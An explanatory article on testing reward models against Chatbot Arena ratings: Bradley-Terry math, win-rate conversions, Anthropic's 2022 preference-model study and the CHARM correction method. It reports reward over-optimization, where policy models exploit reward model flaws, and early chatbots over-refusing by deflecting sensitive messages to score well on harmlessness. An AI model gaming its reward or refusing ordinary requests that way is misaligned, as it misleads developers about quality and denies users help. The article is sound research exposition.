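# Chatbot Arena ratings as a test of whether reward model scores track human preferences

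## Reward models, arena votes and how ratings become win rates

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a chatbot's answer and returns a single score estimating how much people would like that answer. Developers train reward models on human comparisons and then use them wherever asking people would take too long. The main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the chatbot writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the chatbot slightly towards answers with higher scores. Developers also use reward models as judges, to pick the best of several drafts or to compare finished chatbots. In either case, the chatbot that writes the answers is called the policy model.

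All of this works only as far as the score follows what people like. Checking that takes a large body of human judgments, and the best-known public one comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. The site, later renamed LMArena and then Arena in January 2026, turns the votes into a rating for each chatbot. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) states that an ideal reward model should produce scores that correlate strongly with these ratings.

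Using Chatbot Arena ratings to test whether reward model scores track human preferences is sensible, but the ratings and scores are different kinds of numbers. Converting one to the other takes several steps, and some involve choices that change the result.

### What a reward model learns

A reward model is trained on comparisons in which an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. From many thousands of these comparisons, the model has to learn to score individual answers, although the annotators never assign scores.

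The bridge from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Each item has a strength, and the odds that one item beats another depend only on the two strengths. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) writes it as

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j)

with every p above zero. An item of strength 3 beats an item of strength 1 in three comparisons out of four. If each strength is rewritten as e^r, where r can be any number, positive or negative, the same rule takes the form that reward models use:

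P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%.

In a reward model, r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x. Training adjusts the network so that the annotators' choices come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimizing the following loss, averaged over all pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻:

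loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. With a margin of zero, the loss is 0.69. A margin of 2 in favor of the answer the annotator chose lowers the loss to 0.13, while a margin of 2 in favor of the other answer raises it to 2.13, so a confident mistake raises the loss more than a confident success lowers it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

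Only differences enter the loss, and this is why a raw score has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score changes no margin and so changes nothing that training can detect. The freedom goes further than one global constant. *Poolwise* (2026), a paper on using reward models across prompts, contains a short proof that one can add a different amount for each prompt and still leave the loss, the accuracy on pairs and the ranking of answers within a prompt exactly as they were. A reward model could give every answer to cooking questions a score between 10 and 12, and every answer to programming questions a score between −5 and −3, with no penalty at all. A score of 10 would then mark a poor recipe and a score of −3 a fine piece of code. (A model that learns from numerical grades rather than pairs does not have this freedom, since the grades pin down the level for each prompt.)

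If all the chatbots answer the same prompts, the offset for each prompt appears in every chatbot's average score and cancels when we subtract one average from another. If one chatbot answered cooking questions and another answered programming questions, comparing their averages would be worthless.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the sigmoid rule from a broader family of models with logistic noise, and the derivation works only if the scale of that noise is one. With a scale of s, the probability would be σ(margin/s), so a margin of 2 would mean 88% if s were 1 and 73% if s were 2. The standard loss fixes the scale at one, so a margin should equal the natural logarithm of the odds that a person would choose the higher-scoring answer. This holds if the reward model is *calibrated*, meaning that among pairs to which it assigns 73%, people choose the higher-scoring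 answer 73% of the time. Calibration isn't guaranteed on new prompts or on answers from unfamiliar chatbots. If the margins are twice as large as they should be, the answers stay in the same order but nearly every probability is wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behavior of the systems trained with it, and never by its raw score.

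### How the arena collects votes

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and their partners in a group called LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a comparison on the site, called a battle, works. A visitor types any prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can continue the conversation until a winner emerges. In this classic form of the battle, the visitor can vote that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site shows which models wrote the answers only after the vote. Like reward model builders, the designers chose comparison over grading because a large crowd of strangers will not share a grading scale.

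The resulting ranking became a reference for the industry for several reasons. Voting is blind, so people can't favor a model for its famous name, and Arena's *FAQ* confirms that votes cast after the names appear do not count. Visitors write their own prompts, which keep changing, whereas the questions of a fixed benchmark can leak into training data. Votes can also be used to compare responses to everyday requests, many of which have no single correct answer. Chiang and colleagues found good agreement between the crowd's votes and those of expert raters. The volunteers are still a particular group, however, and 77% of the conversations were in English in January 2024.

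Chatbot Arena had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users in January 2024. By mid-August of that year, its public log held 1.8 million battles. Arena (2026) listed 9,241,799 votes on 427 models on its text leaderboard of 22 November. In a company announcement, Arena (2026) claimed more than 82 million votes, while *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) put the number of submitted evaluations at just over 10 million in late June. These last two totals are hard to reconcile, but only the votes behind the ratings matter for a comparison with reward models.

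The 427 models form almost 91,000 possible pairs, so nine million votes spread evenly would give only about 100 votes per pair. Many pairs never met because one model had retired before the other arrived. The Bradley-Terry rule can still compare them through shared opponents. If A has beaten B, and B has beaten C, the rule gives a prediction for A against C. Because battles connect all the models, directly or indirectly, those from 2023 and 2026 can be rated on a single scale. This method assumes that a single number can describe each model's strength, so the ratings cannot represent a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A.

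Arena ratings, like reward scores, have no fixed zero, so they don't show whether voters were satisfied with the answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined 1.26 million arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. In the fourteen pairs with plenty of votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose in every pair, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which model was better.

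Since those early votes, the site has become a company that sells evaluations to the laboratories whose models it ranks. Constantin reports that this business had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Developers can test variants of unreleased models on voters under codenames before a launch. Arena also shares some of its votes with developers, according to its *How It Works*, and publishes data sets of votes for researchers. A reward model may therefore have already trained on arena votes, which makes its agreement with arena ratings a weaker test of whether its scores track human preferences. Arena also no longer relies on votes alone. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records a ranking of AI agents by behavioral signals, from June 2026, and an "Alignment Index", from October, that measures failures such as unauthorized actions and deceptive claims of completion.

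### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena stopped using Elo, the rating system of competitive chess, to compute its published ratings in December 2023, though people still call them "Elo" ratings. After each game, Elo compares the actual result with the one predicted from the two players' current ratings, then shifts each rating by a constant K times the difference. A larger K makes the ratings respond faster to new results but also fluctuate more. Recent games count more than older ones, which suits a chess player who is improving.

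LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that the chess method is the wrong design for chatbots. A model with fixed weights does not improve over time, and the arena has the complete record of battles, so the order of the votes should not matter, but with the chess method it mattered a lot. LMSYS had tried to reduce the fluctuations by shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and combining the resulting ratings. It then switched to fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all votes at once, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The two methods gave very similar ratings and nearly the same ranking, but the Bradley-Terry fit gave much better estimates of uncertainty.

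Arena ratings use the same mathematics as the reward model loss. The difference is that a reward model assigns a score to each answer, while the arena assigns one rating to each model without using the content of the answers.

The fit also assumes that a model does not change while its name stays the same. LMSYS therefore began listing dated versions separately, and found that the March 2023 version of GPT-4 was rated 1201, against 1152 for the June version. It could not immediately tell whether voters preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and opponents had changed, so it put the older version back on the site to collect new votes.

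The current method is still Bradley-Terry, with additions. LMArena released the code as an open-source package, Arena-Rank, which reweights the data so that models with few battles are treated fairly. In May 2026 Arena started to count votes from ordinary one-on-one chats that the site converts into battles partway through. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to the fit for each distortion to keep it out of the ratings. It handles answer length and formatting the same way, which it calls style control. A rating corrected this way predicts the result of a battle in which the corrected factors are equal on both sides, and this can differ from the share of votes a model actually received.

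### What a rating gap is worth

The arena kept the units of chess. If R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The result is the Elo-derived win rate: the share of battles that A should win against B, given their ratings.

| Rating gap (points) | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 57 | 58.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
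| 200 | 76.0% |

The rows for 100 and 200 points show how to compare two models through a shared opponent. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should beat C in 76% of battles.

Chatbot Arena counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. A 64% win rate over a hundred battles can therefore mean 64 wins and 36 losses, or 50 wins, 28 ties and 22 losses. A reward model hardly ever produces a tie, because two different answers almost never get exactly the same score. Zhu and colleagues argue that this does no harm, since splitting the ties evenly between the two sides leaves every rating unchanged. The arithmetic is correct, but a reward model scores one answer higher in each of those 28 tied battles, and it will match the 64% only if it favors each side in about half of them.

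To compare ratings with reward margins, one sets the two formulas equal. A margin of d in natural log-odds corresponds to odds of e^d, and a gap of Δ rating points corresponds to odds of 10^(Δ/400). Hence

Δ = 400 · d / ln 10 ≈ 174 · d

A margin of 1 is worth 174 rating points, or a 73% win rate.

By this measure the leading chatbots are very close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese technology site, reproduces the text leaderboard for 31 August to 6 September 2026, with Claude Fable 5 first at 1507 and Muse Spark 1.1 tenth at 1492. That 15-point gap corresponds to a 52% win rate for the first-place model against the tenth, or a reward margin of less than 0.09. By 22 November the gap between first and tenth had grown to 26 points, which still corresponds to a win rate of only 54%.

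Differences this small take many votes to establish. If two models met head to head and there were no ties, it would take roughly 2,000 votes to tell a 15-point gap from an even match at the usual 95% level, and well over 100,000 for the 2 points between first and second place in September. Claude Fable 5.1, then new to the list, ranked third at 1504 ± 11 points, based on 2,906 votes. Its range overlapped with that of every other model in the top ten. Arena now prints a "rank spread" beside each rank, which gives the best and worst ranks that the uncertainty allows. Voters have barely settled the order of the top ten, so a reward model should not be faulted for ordering them differently, and a fair test needs models whose ratings are further apart.

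### Three ways to turn reward scores into a win rate

The counterpart to the Elo-derived win rate is the RM-derived win rate, the share that one model wins against another when a reward model's scores decide instead of people. To get it, a researcher collects answers from both models to the same prompts, scores them all and takes the margin on each prompt. At this point there is a list of margins, and at least three reasonable ways to boil it down to one percentage:

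- average the margins and apply the sigmoid to the average;
- apply the sigmoid to each margin and average the resulting probabilities;
- count the prompts on which the model has the higher score.

Different ways of converting reward scores into a win rate can give very different results. Suppose model A scores 4 higher than model B on half of the prompts and 2 lower on the other half. The average margin is +1, and its sigmoid gives A a win rate of 73%. The sigmoids of the individual margins are 98% and 12%, which average to 55%. Counting the prompts on which A scores higher gives 50%. These win rates correspond to rating leads for A of 174, 35 and 0 points.

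The average margin gives so high a figure because the scores have no ceiling. A lead of 4 counts twice as much as a deficit of 2, although in probabilities a lead of 4 is already close to certainty and a lead of 8 would add almost nothing. One can see the effect by stretching or shrinking the scores while leaving every preference in place:

| Margins (equally often) | Sigmoid of the average margin | Average of the sigmoids | Count of wins |
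|---|---|---|---|
| +2 and −1 | 62% | 57% | 50% |
| +4 and −2 | 73% | 55% | 50% |
| +8 and −4 | 88% | 51% | 50% |

The scale of the scores doesn't affect counting, but it does affect the other two methods, whose results in this example move in opposite directions as the scores grow. A researcher who uses either of those methods is relying on the reward model's calibration as well as its ability to distinguish good answers from bad.

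Zhu and colleagues average the sigmoids, with good reason. An arena win rate is an average over many battles, each decided by one voter. If σ(margin) is the probability that a voter picks A's answer on a given prompt, the average of these probabilities is the share of votes A should expect. Counting the prompts on which A's answer scores higher can give the wrong win rate even if the reward model always identifies the more popular answer, because the count ignores how divided people are. If 70% of people would pick A's answer on every prompt, the arena would record a win rate of about 70%, but counting would give A a win rate of 100%.

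Still, when a reward model's calibration is poor or unknown, counting wins is safer than running its scores through a sigmoid if the goal is to learn which model is ahead and not by how much. Percentages from different methods are not directly comparable, and a published gap between RM-derived and Elo-derived win rates may reflect the scale of the scores as well as a real difference in preferences.

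Under every method, the two figures can also differ because the arena's is based on prompts its visitors typed, while the reward model's is based on prompts the researcher chose. If model A is better at code and model B at poetry, a list with mostly programming prompts will favor A even when the reward model agrees with the voters about every individual answer.

### What it can mean to track human preferences

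The claim that a reward model tracks human preferences combines three separate claims, and evidence for one is often rather weak evidence for the others.

The narrowest claim is about single battles, and it is measured by pair accuracy, which is how often the reward model gives the higher score to the answer the voter chose from the two shown. The maximum is below 100% because people disagree. If 64% of voters would choose A's answer on some prompt, even a perfect reward model will match a randomly chosen voter only 64% of the time on that prompt. A pair accuracy of 70% can therefore be poor or close to the best possible, depending on how divided the voters were.

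A reward model's mistakes on single battles may not change the system ranking, which is the order of whole chatbots after combining many scores or votes for each. Suppose voters prefer A to B in 64% of battles, and the reward model agrees with the voter in only 65% of cases but is equally likely to be wrong whichever chatbot the voter preferred. A then wins 54% of the battles by the reward model's scores. This shrinks A's lead from 100 rating points to about 30, but with enough prompts the reward model will still rank A above B.

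Errors that all favor one chatbot do not average out. If voters choose chatbots A and B equally often, a reward model that matches the voter in 90% of battles (better than would be realistic) but always errs in B's favor will give B 60% of the wins. That looks like a lead of about 70 rating points, nearly five times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. A reward model with excellent pair accuracy can therefore get the ranking wrong, while a mediocre one can get it right if its errors are unrelated to which chatbot wrote the answer. Pair accuracy alone does not show whether they are related.

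The third claim is that people will like a chatbot better if it is trained to raise its reward model score. Developers care about this claim most, because they built the reward model for that purpose. Neither pair accuracy nor a correct ranking settles it, because both measure the reward model on existing answers from chatbots that weren't tuned to please it. Training searches for high-scoring answers, and it will find some that people love and others that the reward model overrates. As training continues, the overrated answers can come to dominate, until the score keeps rising while real preference stalls or falls. Researchers call this over-optimization. A flaw that affects one answer in a thousand hardly shows in a ranking of existing chatbots, but a policy model under training may learn to produce that kind of answer every time. The direct test is to train chatbots on the scores and have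 people vote on the results, which costs far more than scoring existing answers.

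## The 2022 precursor: Anthropic's preference model scores against crowdworker Elo

In April 2022, a year before Chatbot Arena opened, Anthropic published the earliest detailed version of this test. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained chatbots on scores from reward models, which the paper calls "preference models", and had paid crowdworkers compare the results. The crowdworkers preferred the trained chatbots to the one training started from, but by less than the scores predicted, and the researchers investigated why.

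### From crowdworkers' choices to Elo ratings

A crowdworker wrote a message asking for help with any text-based task, saw two answers and chose the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen answer, and a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. To rate chatbots against each other, Anthropic had a different chatbot write each answer. This is close to an arena battle, except that workers chose at every turn. Anthropic also threw out comparisons in which the worker was unsure, whereas the arena counts a tie as half a win.

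Early in the project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing, and later found that its researchers agreed with them on only about 63% of comparisons. It had told the workers that lying isn't helpful, but they often preferred answers with broken web links.

If chatbot A won N_A comparisons against chatbot B and lost N_B, the log-likelihood of that record is

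log P = −N_A · log(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)) − N_B · log(1 + e^(r_A − r_B))

where r is a chatbot's Elo rating divided by 174, which turns it into natural log-odds. Anthropic chose the ratings that made the sum of these terms over all pairs as large as possible. With only two chatbots the solution is simple: r_A − r_B equals ln(N_A/N_B), so 640 wins against 360 losses give a gap of 0.58, or 100 Elo points. With more chatbots, usually no set of ratings reproduces every pair's record exactly, and the fit finds the best compromise. Chatbot Arena adopted essentially the same method in December 2023.

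The reward model's scores were in log-odds, so the researchers multiplied score differences by 174 to predict Elo gaps. They describe win rates, Elo ratings and reward scores as conceptually interchangeable, but this is true only while the reward model is calibrated.

### Good calibration on ordinary answers

To check calibration, Bai and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the difference in their scores and counted how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring answer. For reward models trained only on helpfulness data, the results lay very close to the sigmoid curve. Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness data and "red-teaming" data, in which workers tried to provoke harmful answers, were slightly under-confident, meaning that workers agreed with them a little more often than the score differences implied.

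The final reward model agreed with the workers less often as the answers improved. It matched their choices 74% of the time on answers mostly from the initial chatbot, 70% on answers that a reward model had already picked as the best of several drafts (usually 16), and 67% on answers from chatbots trained with RLHF. Part of the decline is natural, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. But the reward model's training data also contained few excellent answers, so it was least reliable at the high scores that reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

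The reward models made some large errors. One test question asked how US presidential elections work. One answer was an honest admission of ignorance with a suggestion to search Google, and the other was fluent but gave wrong numbers of electors. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer by hand, and the models had trained only on text written by chatbots, which may explain the mistake. Still, the example shows that bad answers can get high scores, and a training algorithm that searches for high scores may find them.

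### Where the scores and the crowdworkers part

The researchers saved snapshots of their 52-billion-parameter chatbot during reinforcement learning and had crowdworkers compare them to measure each snapshot's Elo rating relative to the chatbot at the start of training. They also computed a predicted rating from the reward model's scores for each snapshot's answers to prompts held out from training. The ratings based on crowdworkers' choices rose significantly during training, but the predicted ratings were significantly higher.

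Bai and colleagues suggest three causes, one of which is that the conversations differed. On the held-out prompts, a snapshot wrote only the final answer in a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' tests, the snapshots being compared wrote the chatbot's side from the beginning.

Another is that score differences may not add up. If snapshot A scores 2 above B, and B scores 2 above C, then A scores 4 above C, which predicts a 98% win rate and a lead of nearly 700 Elo points. But even if both margins of 2 were perfectly calibrated, workers could choose A over C only 95% of the time, a lead of about 510 points.

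The remaining possibility is that the reward model really did overrate the trained chatbot's answers. To separate these causes, the researchers calculated the ratings in four ways:

| Measurement | Conversations | Basis of the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Held-out prompts | Average reward score, converted to Elo |
| Mean score on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' own | Average reward score, converted to Elo |
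| Reward model ranking on crowdworker data | Crowdworkers' own | Elo fit that counts the higher-scoring answer as the winner |
| Crowdworker preferences | Crowdworkers' own | Elo fit to the workers' choices |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Moving from held-out prompts to the crowdworkers' conversations removed a significant part of the gap, so a fair comparison has to score the same conversations that people judged. Counting wins instead of averaging scores made no significant difference. The last two rows use the same answers and the same fitting method, and differ only in whether the reward model or a person picks the winner. The gap between them is therefore the best evidence that the reward model misjudged the answers, though it may still be somewhat exaggerated, because counting wins overstates a lead when people are divided.

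### Two reward models from one data set

Having people compare many snapshots is slow and expensive, so Anthropic also looked for a cheaper warning sign. The researchers split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They used one, the train model, for reinforcement learning and the other, the test model, only to score the results. Raw scores have no natural zero, so the researchers first subtracted each model's average score on a common set of answers.

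The two scores agreed closely up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the train model gave the chatbot a higher average score than the test model did, because the chatbot was learning to exploit features of the train model that the other half of the data did not support. Across seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, larger reward models were harder to exploit. The 150,000 figure is specific to this set-up, which limited answers to 32 tokens (about 25 words), and in other systems the scores may diverge earlier or later.

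The test model can't substitute for people, because both reward models learned from the same kind of data and may share the same mistakes. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), several reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data all gave a good score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question. If the train and test models share an error like this, their scores can rise together while the answers get worse.

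Lambert's *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF, distinguishes overfitting from over-optimization. An overfitted model does well on the training examples but worse on new examples of the same task. An over-optimized model gets better at the measured task, even on new examples, while getting worse at the real goal of satisfying users. By these definitions, Anthropic's split mostly detects overfitting to one half of the data, while the comparison with crowdworkers tests the real goal. Lambert, however, presents the split as a way to measure over-optimization.

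### Why optimization finds the errors

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which appeared six months after Anthropic's paper, studied over-optimization systematically. Human labels cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimized answers against the proxies. The proxy score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. The fall came later and was gentler with larger proxies.

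Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot drifts far from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty did not measurably improve the gold score for a given amount of drift. The gold model is a stand-in for human raters, so the exact curves may not carry over to them.

Optimization can quickly find a rare flaw in a reward model. Suppose the model badly overrates one answer in a thousand, too few to affect its pair accuracy much. If a developer generates 16 drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, there is a 1.6% chance that the drafts include an overrated answer. With 1,000 drafts the chance is 63%, and an overrated answer, if present, will probably score highest. A reward model's agreement with people on ordinary answers is therefore weak evidence that it will agree with them on answers optimized against it.

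Earlier in the project, many of Anthropic's chatbots answered any remotely sensitive message with the same exaggerated response, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Refusing or deflecting is an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and the chatbots' harmlessness scores had climbed to the upper edge of the range in the training data. Their helpfulness scores had not, so the researchers concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness and under-optimized for helpfulness.

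Optimizing against an imperfect reward model can make quality rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. It argues that the pattern depends on how the reward model's errors relate to the behavior that optimization favors. In Anthropic's comparison with crowdworkers, the trained chatbots improved less than their preference model scores implied, but they stayed ahead of the starting chatbot.

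To address the problem, Anthropic kept collecting votes. Roughly every week for about five weeks, it gave crowdworkers its newest chatbots, added their choices to the data, and trained new reward models and chatbots. In a controlled comparison with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot whose data included these newer answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, later simulated four rounds of the process, with a large reward model in place of people. Over-optimization tended to decrease with each round, but the improvements got smaller after the third, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth in every variant they tried.

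### A follow-up on the same data

Anthropic released its helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons as the HH-RLHF data set, which became a standard resource for alignment research. In September 2024, Liu, Yi and colleagues used it in *Elephant in the Room* to check whether existing reward models could stand in for human raters. They took answers from Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, after it had been trained with reinforcement learning. Three postgraduates scored the answers for harmlessness, helpfulness, accuracy, completeness and fluency, and the researchers plotted the average human scores against those of two reward models.

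A reward model based on GPT-J tracked the human scores poorly, while Starling-34B tracked them reasonably well. The paper shows this in a scatter plot but gives no correlation coefficient. Starling-34B also had higher pair accuracy, at 80% on the mixed test set against GPT-J's 67%. On harmlessness, GPT-J's 45% was worse than guessing. The researchers had GPT-4 relabel the test pairs, and it reversed the crowdworkers' choice in 28% of the pairs they kept from the mixed set, so the accuracy figures measure agreement with GPT-4 as well as with people.

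The scatter plot also makes the reward models look more accurate than they are on single answers. To make the plot clearer, Liu and colleagues divided each part of the test data into five shards and plotted only each shard's average, so errors on single answers largely canceled out. Suppose a reward model's scores are unrelated to human scores within each of two groups of prompts, but both scores average one standard deviation higher in the second group. The correlation would be 0.2 across single answers, but 0.96 across shard averages if each group were split separately into shards of 100 answers.

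The plot could also make a reward model look bad even if it ordered the answers to every prompt correctly, because each shard contains different prompts and the model's scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt.

Liu and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with four reward models of about the same size. Human raters compared each resulting chatbot's answers with the preferred answers in the data set:

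| Reward model used in training | Pair accuracy, mixed test set | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46% | 51% | 24% | 25% |
| Ziya-7B | 70% | 58% | 20% | 22% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Starling-7B | 78% | 80% | 18% | 2% |

Beaver-7B gave the highest scores during training and produced the worst chatbot, while Starling-7B gave the lowest scores and produced the best. The researchers suspect that inaccurate reward models caused this, but scores from different reward models have no common zero or scale, so their levels would not be comparable even if all four models were accurate.

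Pair accuracy did better, since more accurate reward models generally produced better chatbots, but differences in accuracy poorly predicted differences in wins. Beaver-7B and Ziya-7B differ by 24 points in accuracy but only 7 in wins, while Ziya-7B and Pythia-6.9B differ by 2 points in accuracy and 22 in wins. Four reward models are too few to establish a rule, but these results give little reason to expect a small gain in accuracy on existing answers to bring a similarly small gain after training.

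## CHARM: checking reward models against Elo-derived win rates and correcting them

Anthropic had to hire crowdworkers to measure how much its reward scores overstated people's preferences. By 2025, Chatbot Arena had rated enough chatbots for researchers to make a similar check using existing votes. Zhu and colleagues did this in *CHARM* ("CHatbot Arena calibrated Reward Modeling"), published in April 2025 and revised in March 2026. They found that five widely used reward models ranked chatbots in roughly the same order as arena voters did but scored a few of them far too high. They then used the arena ratings to correct the reward models.

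### Five reward models and 24 chatbots

Ideally, a reward model's scores would correlate strongly with arena ratings. Zhu and colleagues tested existing reward models against this ideal using answers from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 questions in which a language model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed version of GPT-4. AlpacaEval keeps the answers of 228 chatbots, and the researchers chose 24 that also had arena ratings, from Gemma-2b-it at 990 points to GPT-4o at 1285. They had each reward model score all the answers, then averaged the scores for each chatbot. Because every chatbot answered the same questions, the arbitrary offset in a reward model's scores for each prompt cancels out when the averages are compared.

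For all five reward models, the average scores correlated strongly and positively with the arena ratings. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the best of the 24 chatbots should beat the worst in about 85% of battles, and almost any sensible measure can distinguish chatbots that differ that much. A ranking can also correlate strongly with the arena's and still badly misplace individual chatbots. Ordering the 24 chatbots by AlpacaEval win rate gives a rank correlation of 0.93 with the arena's order (1 would mean identical orders), yet it moves one chatbot from ninth place to first.

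That chatbot is Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO (Gemma-SimPO), a version of Google's small Gemma 2 chatbot trained further with SimPO ("simple preference optimization"). Like DPO, SimPO trains a chatbot directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. AlpacaEval's judge gave Gemma-SimPO a win rate of 72.4%, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o in second place. The reward models also gave it very high scores, sometimes above those of chatbots with much higher arena ratings.

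Other chatbots besides Gemma-SimPO also scored surprisingly well. When Zhu and colleagues scored the answers of all 228 chatbots, many that had gone through preference optimization reached the top 60, most of them small (around 7 billion parameters). The researchers conclude that reward models favor a whole class of chatbots, probably because of shared training methods or data. Many of the 228 had never entered the arena, so no votes can confirm that the reward models overrated them, but it would be surprising if so many small chatbots were really better than the leading commercial ones.

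AlpacaEval's questions also differ from the prompts that arena visitors type. Zhu and colleagues report that AlpacaEval's results have a 98% rank correlation with the arena's, but this is weak evidence about Gemma-SimPO, the chatbot on which the two disagree most. People might like its answers to these 805 questions better than arena visitors liked its answers to their own. To rule this out, someone would have to collect votes on the AlpacaEval answers.

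### How far the reward models overrated Gemma-SimPO

Zhu and colleagues compared Gemma-SimPO, with its arena rating of 1216, with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI chatbot rated about 1273. The 57-point gap gives Gemma-SimPO an Elo-derived win rate of 42%. For the RM-derived win rate, they averaged the sigmoids of the margins. They then defined the *mismatch degree* of a pair of chatbots as

MD = |P_RM − P_Elo| / max(P_Elo, 1 − P_Elo)

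where P_RM and P_Elo are the two win rates of the same chatbot. The denominator is the largest error possible for the pair. The mismatch degree is therefore 0 when the win rates agree and 1 when the reward model gives every battle to the chatbot that voters rate lower.

Skywork-RM, a reward model from the AI company Skywork, had a mismatch degree of 0.639. Multiplying this by the denominator, 0.58, gives an error of 37 percentage points, so Skywork-RM must have given Gemma-SimPO a win rate of about 79%. That win rate corresponds to a lead of 230 rating points, but voters placed Gemma-SimPO 57 points behind. The 287-point error is nearly as large as the rating range of all 24 chatbots, from Gemma-2b-it to GPT-4o.

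The same arithmetic gives approximate win rates for the other four reward models:

| Source of the win rate | Mismatch degree | Gemma-SimPO's win rate against GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Arena ratings | – | 42% |
| Skywork-RM | 0.639 | 79% |
| FsfairX-RM | 0.554 | 74% |
| Mistral-RM | 0.528 | 73% |
| GRM-RM | 0.508 | 71% |
| BTRM-RM | 0.162 | 51% |

The figure for BTRM-RM assumes that it also erred in Gemma-SimPO's favor. The mismatch degree ignores the direction of the error, so a win rate of 32% would give the same value.

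Zhu and colleagues call it *model preference bias* when a reward model scores one chatbot's answers higher than human votes warrant. The bias seems to come mostly from preference optimization. With Skywork-RM and the same opponent, the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it had a mismatch degree of only 0.155. The two chatbots have the same size and architecture but differ in the extra training.

The researchers particularly suspect that preference optimization on labels written by language models leads to overrating. A chatbot trained this way learns to produce what an automated judge scores highly, and if reward models share some of the judge's biases, they will overrate the chatbot too. This would be a form of over-optimization in which training against one judge also inflates the scores given by others. It is a conjecture, since Zhu and colleagues did not train chatbots on human and machine labels to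 compare them.

### What else the mismatch degree picks up

A low mismatch degree doesn't mean that a reward model is good. A useless model that gives every answer the same score has an RM-derived win rate of 50% for every pair, so its mismatch degree for Gemma-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini is 0.08/0.58, or 0.14. All five real reward models have higher values, though the value for BTRM-RM, the least biased of them by this measure, is only slightly higher.

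The metric also mixes bias with poor calibration, because the average of the sigmoids depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose 64% of voters would prefer chatbot A to chatbot B on every prompt. A calibrated reward model would give A a margin of 0.58. If another reward model triples the margin between any two chatbots, A's predicted win rate rises to 85%, and the mismatch degree is 0.33. This reward model is not biased toward any chatbot, yet its mismatch degree is higher than the 0.225 that Skywork-RM had for Gemma-2-27b-it, a larger relative of Gemma-SimPO.

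Stretched scores are unlikely to explain Gemma-SimPO's mismatch. Stretching alone could turn a true win rate of 42% into 79% only if voters were split almost evenly on about four prompts out of five and rejected Gemma-SimPO almost unanimously on the rest. Most of the mismatch is therefore probably real bias in its favor, but the small differences between other chatbots, or between reward models with different scales, may not reflect real bias.

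### Correcting the labels with one number

CHARM corrects a reward model by training it further on pairs of answers, one from a chatbot that the reward model overrates and one from a reference chatbot. Zhu and colleagues used Gemma-SimPO as the overrated chatbot and GPT-4o-mini as the reference. They sampled 20,000 instructions from Preference700K, which combines human and machine preference data from eight sources, had both chatbots answer them, and scored the answers with the reward model.

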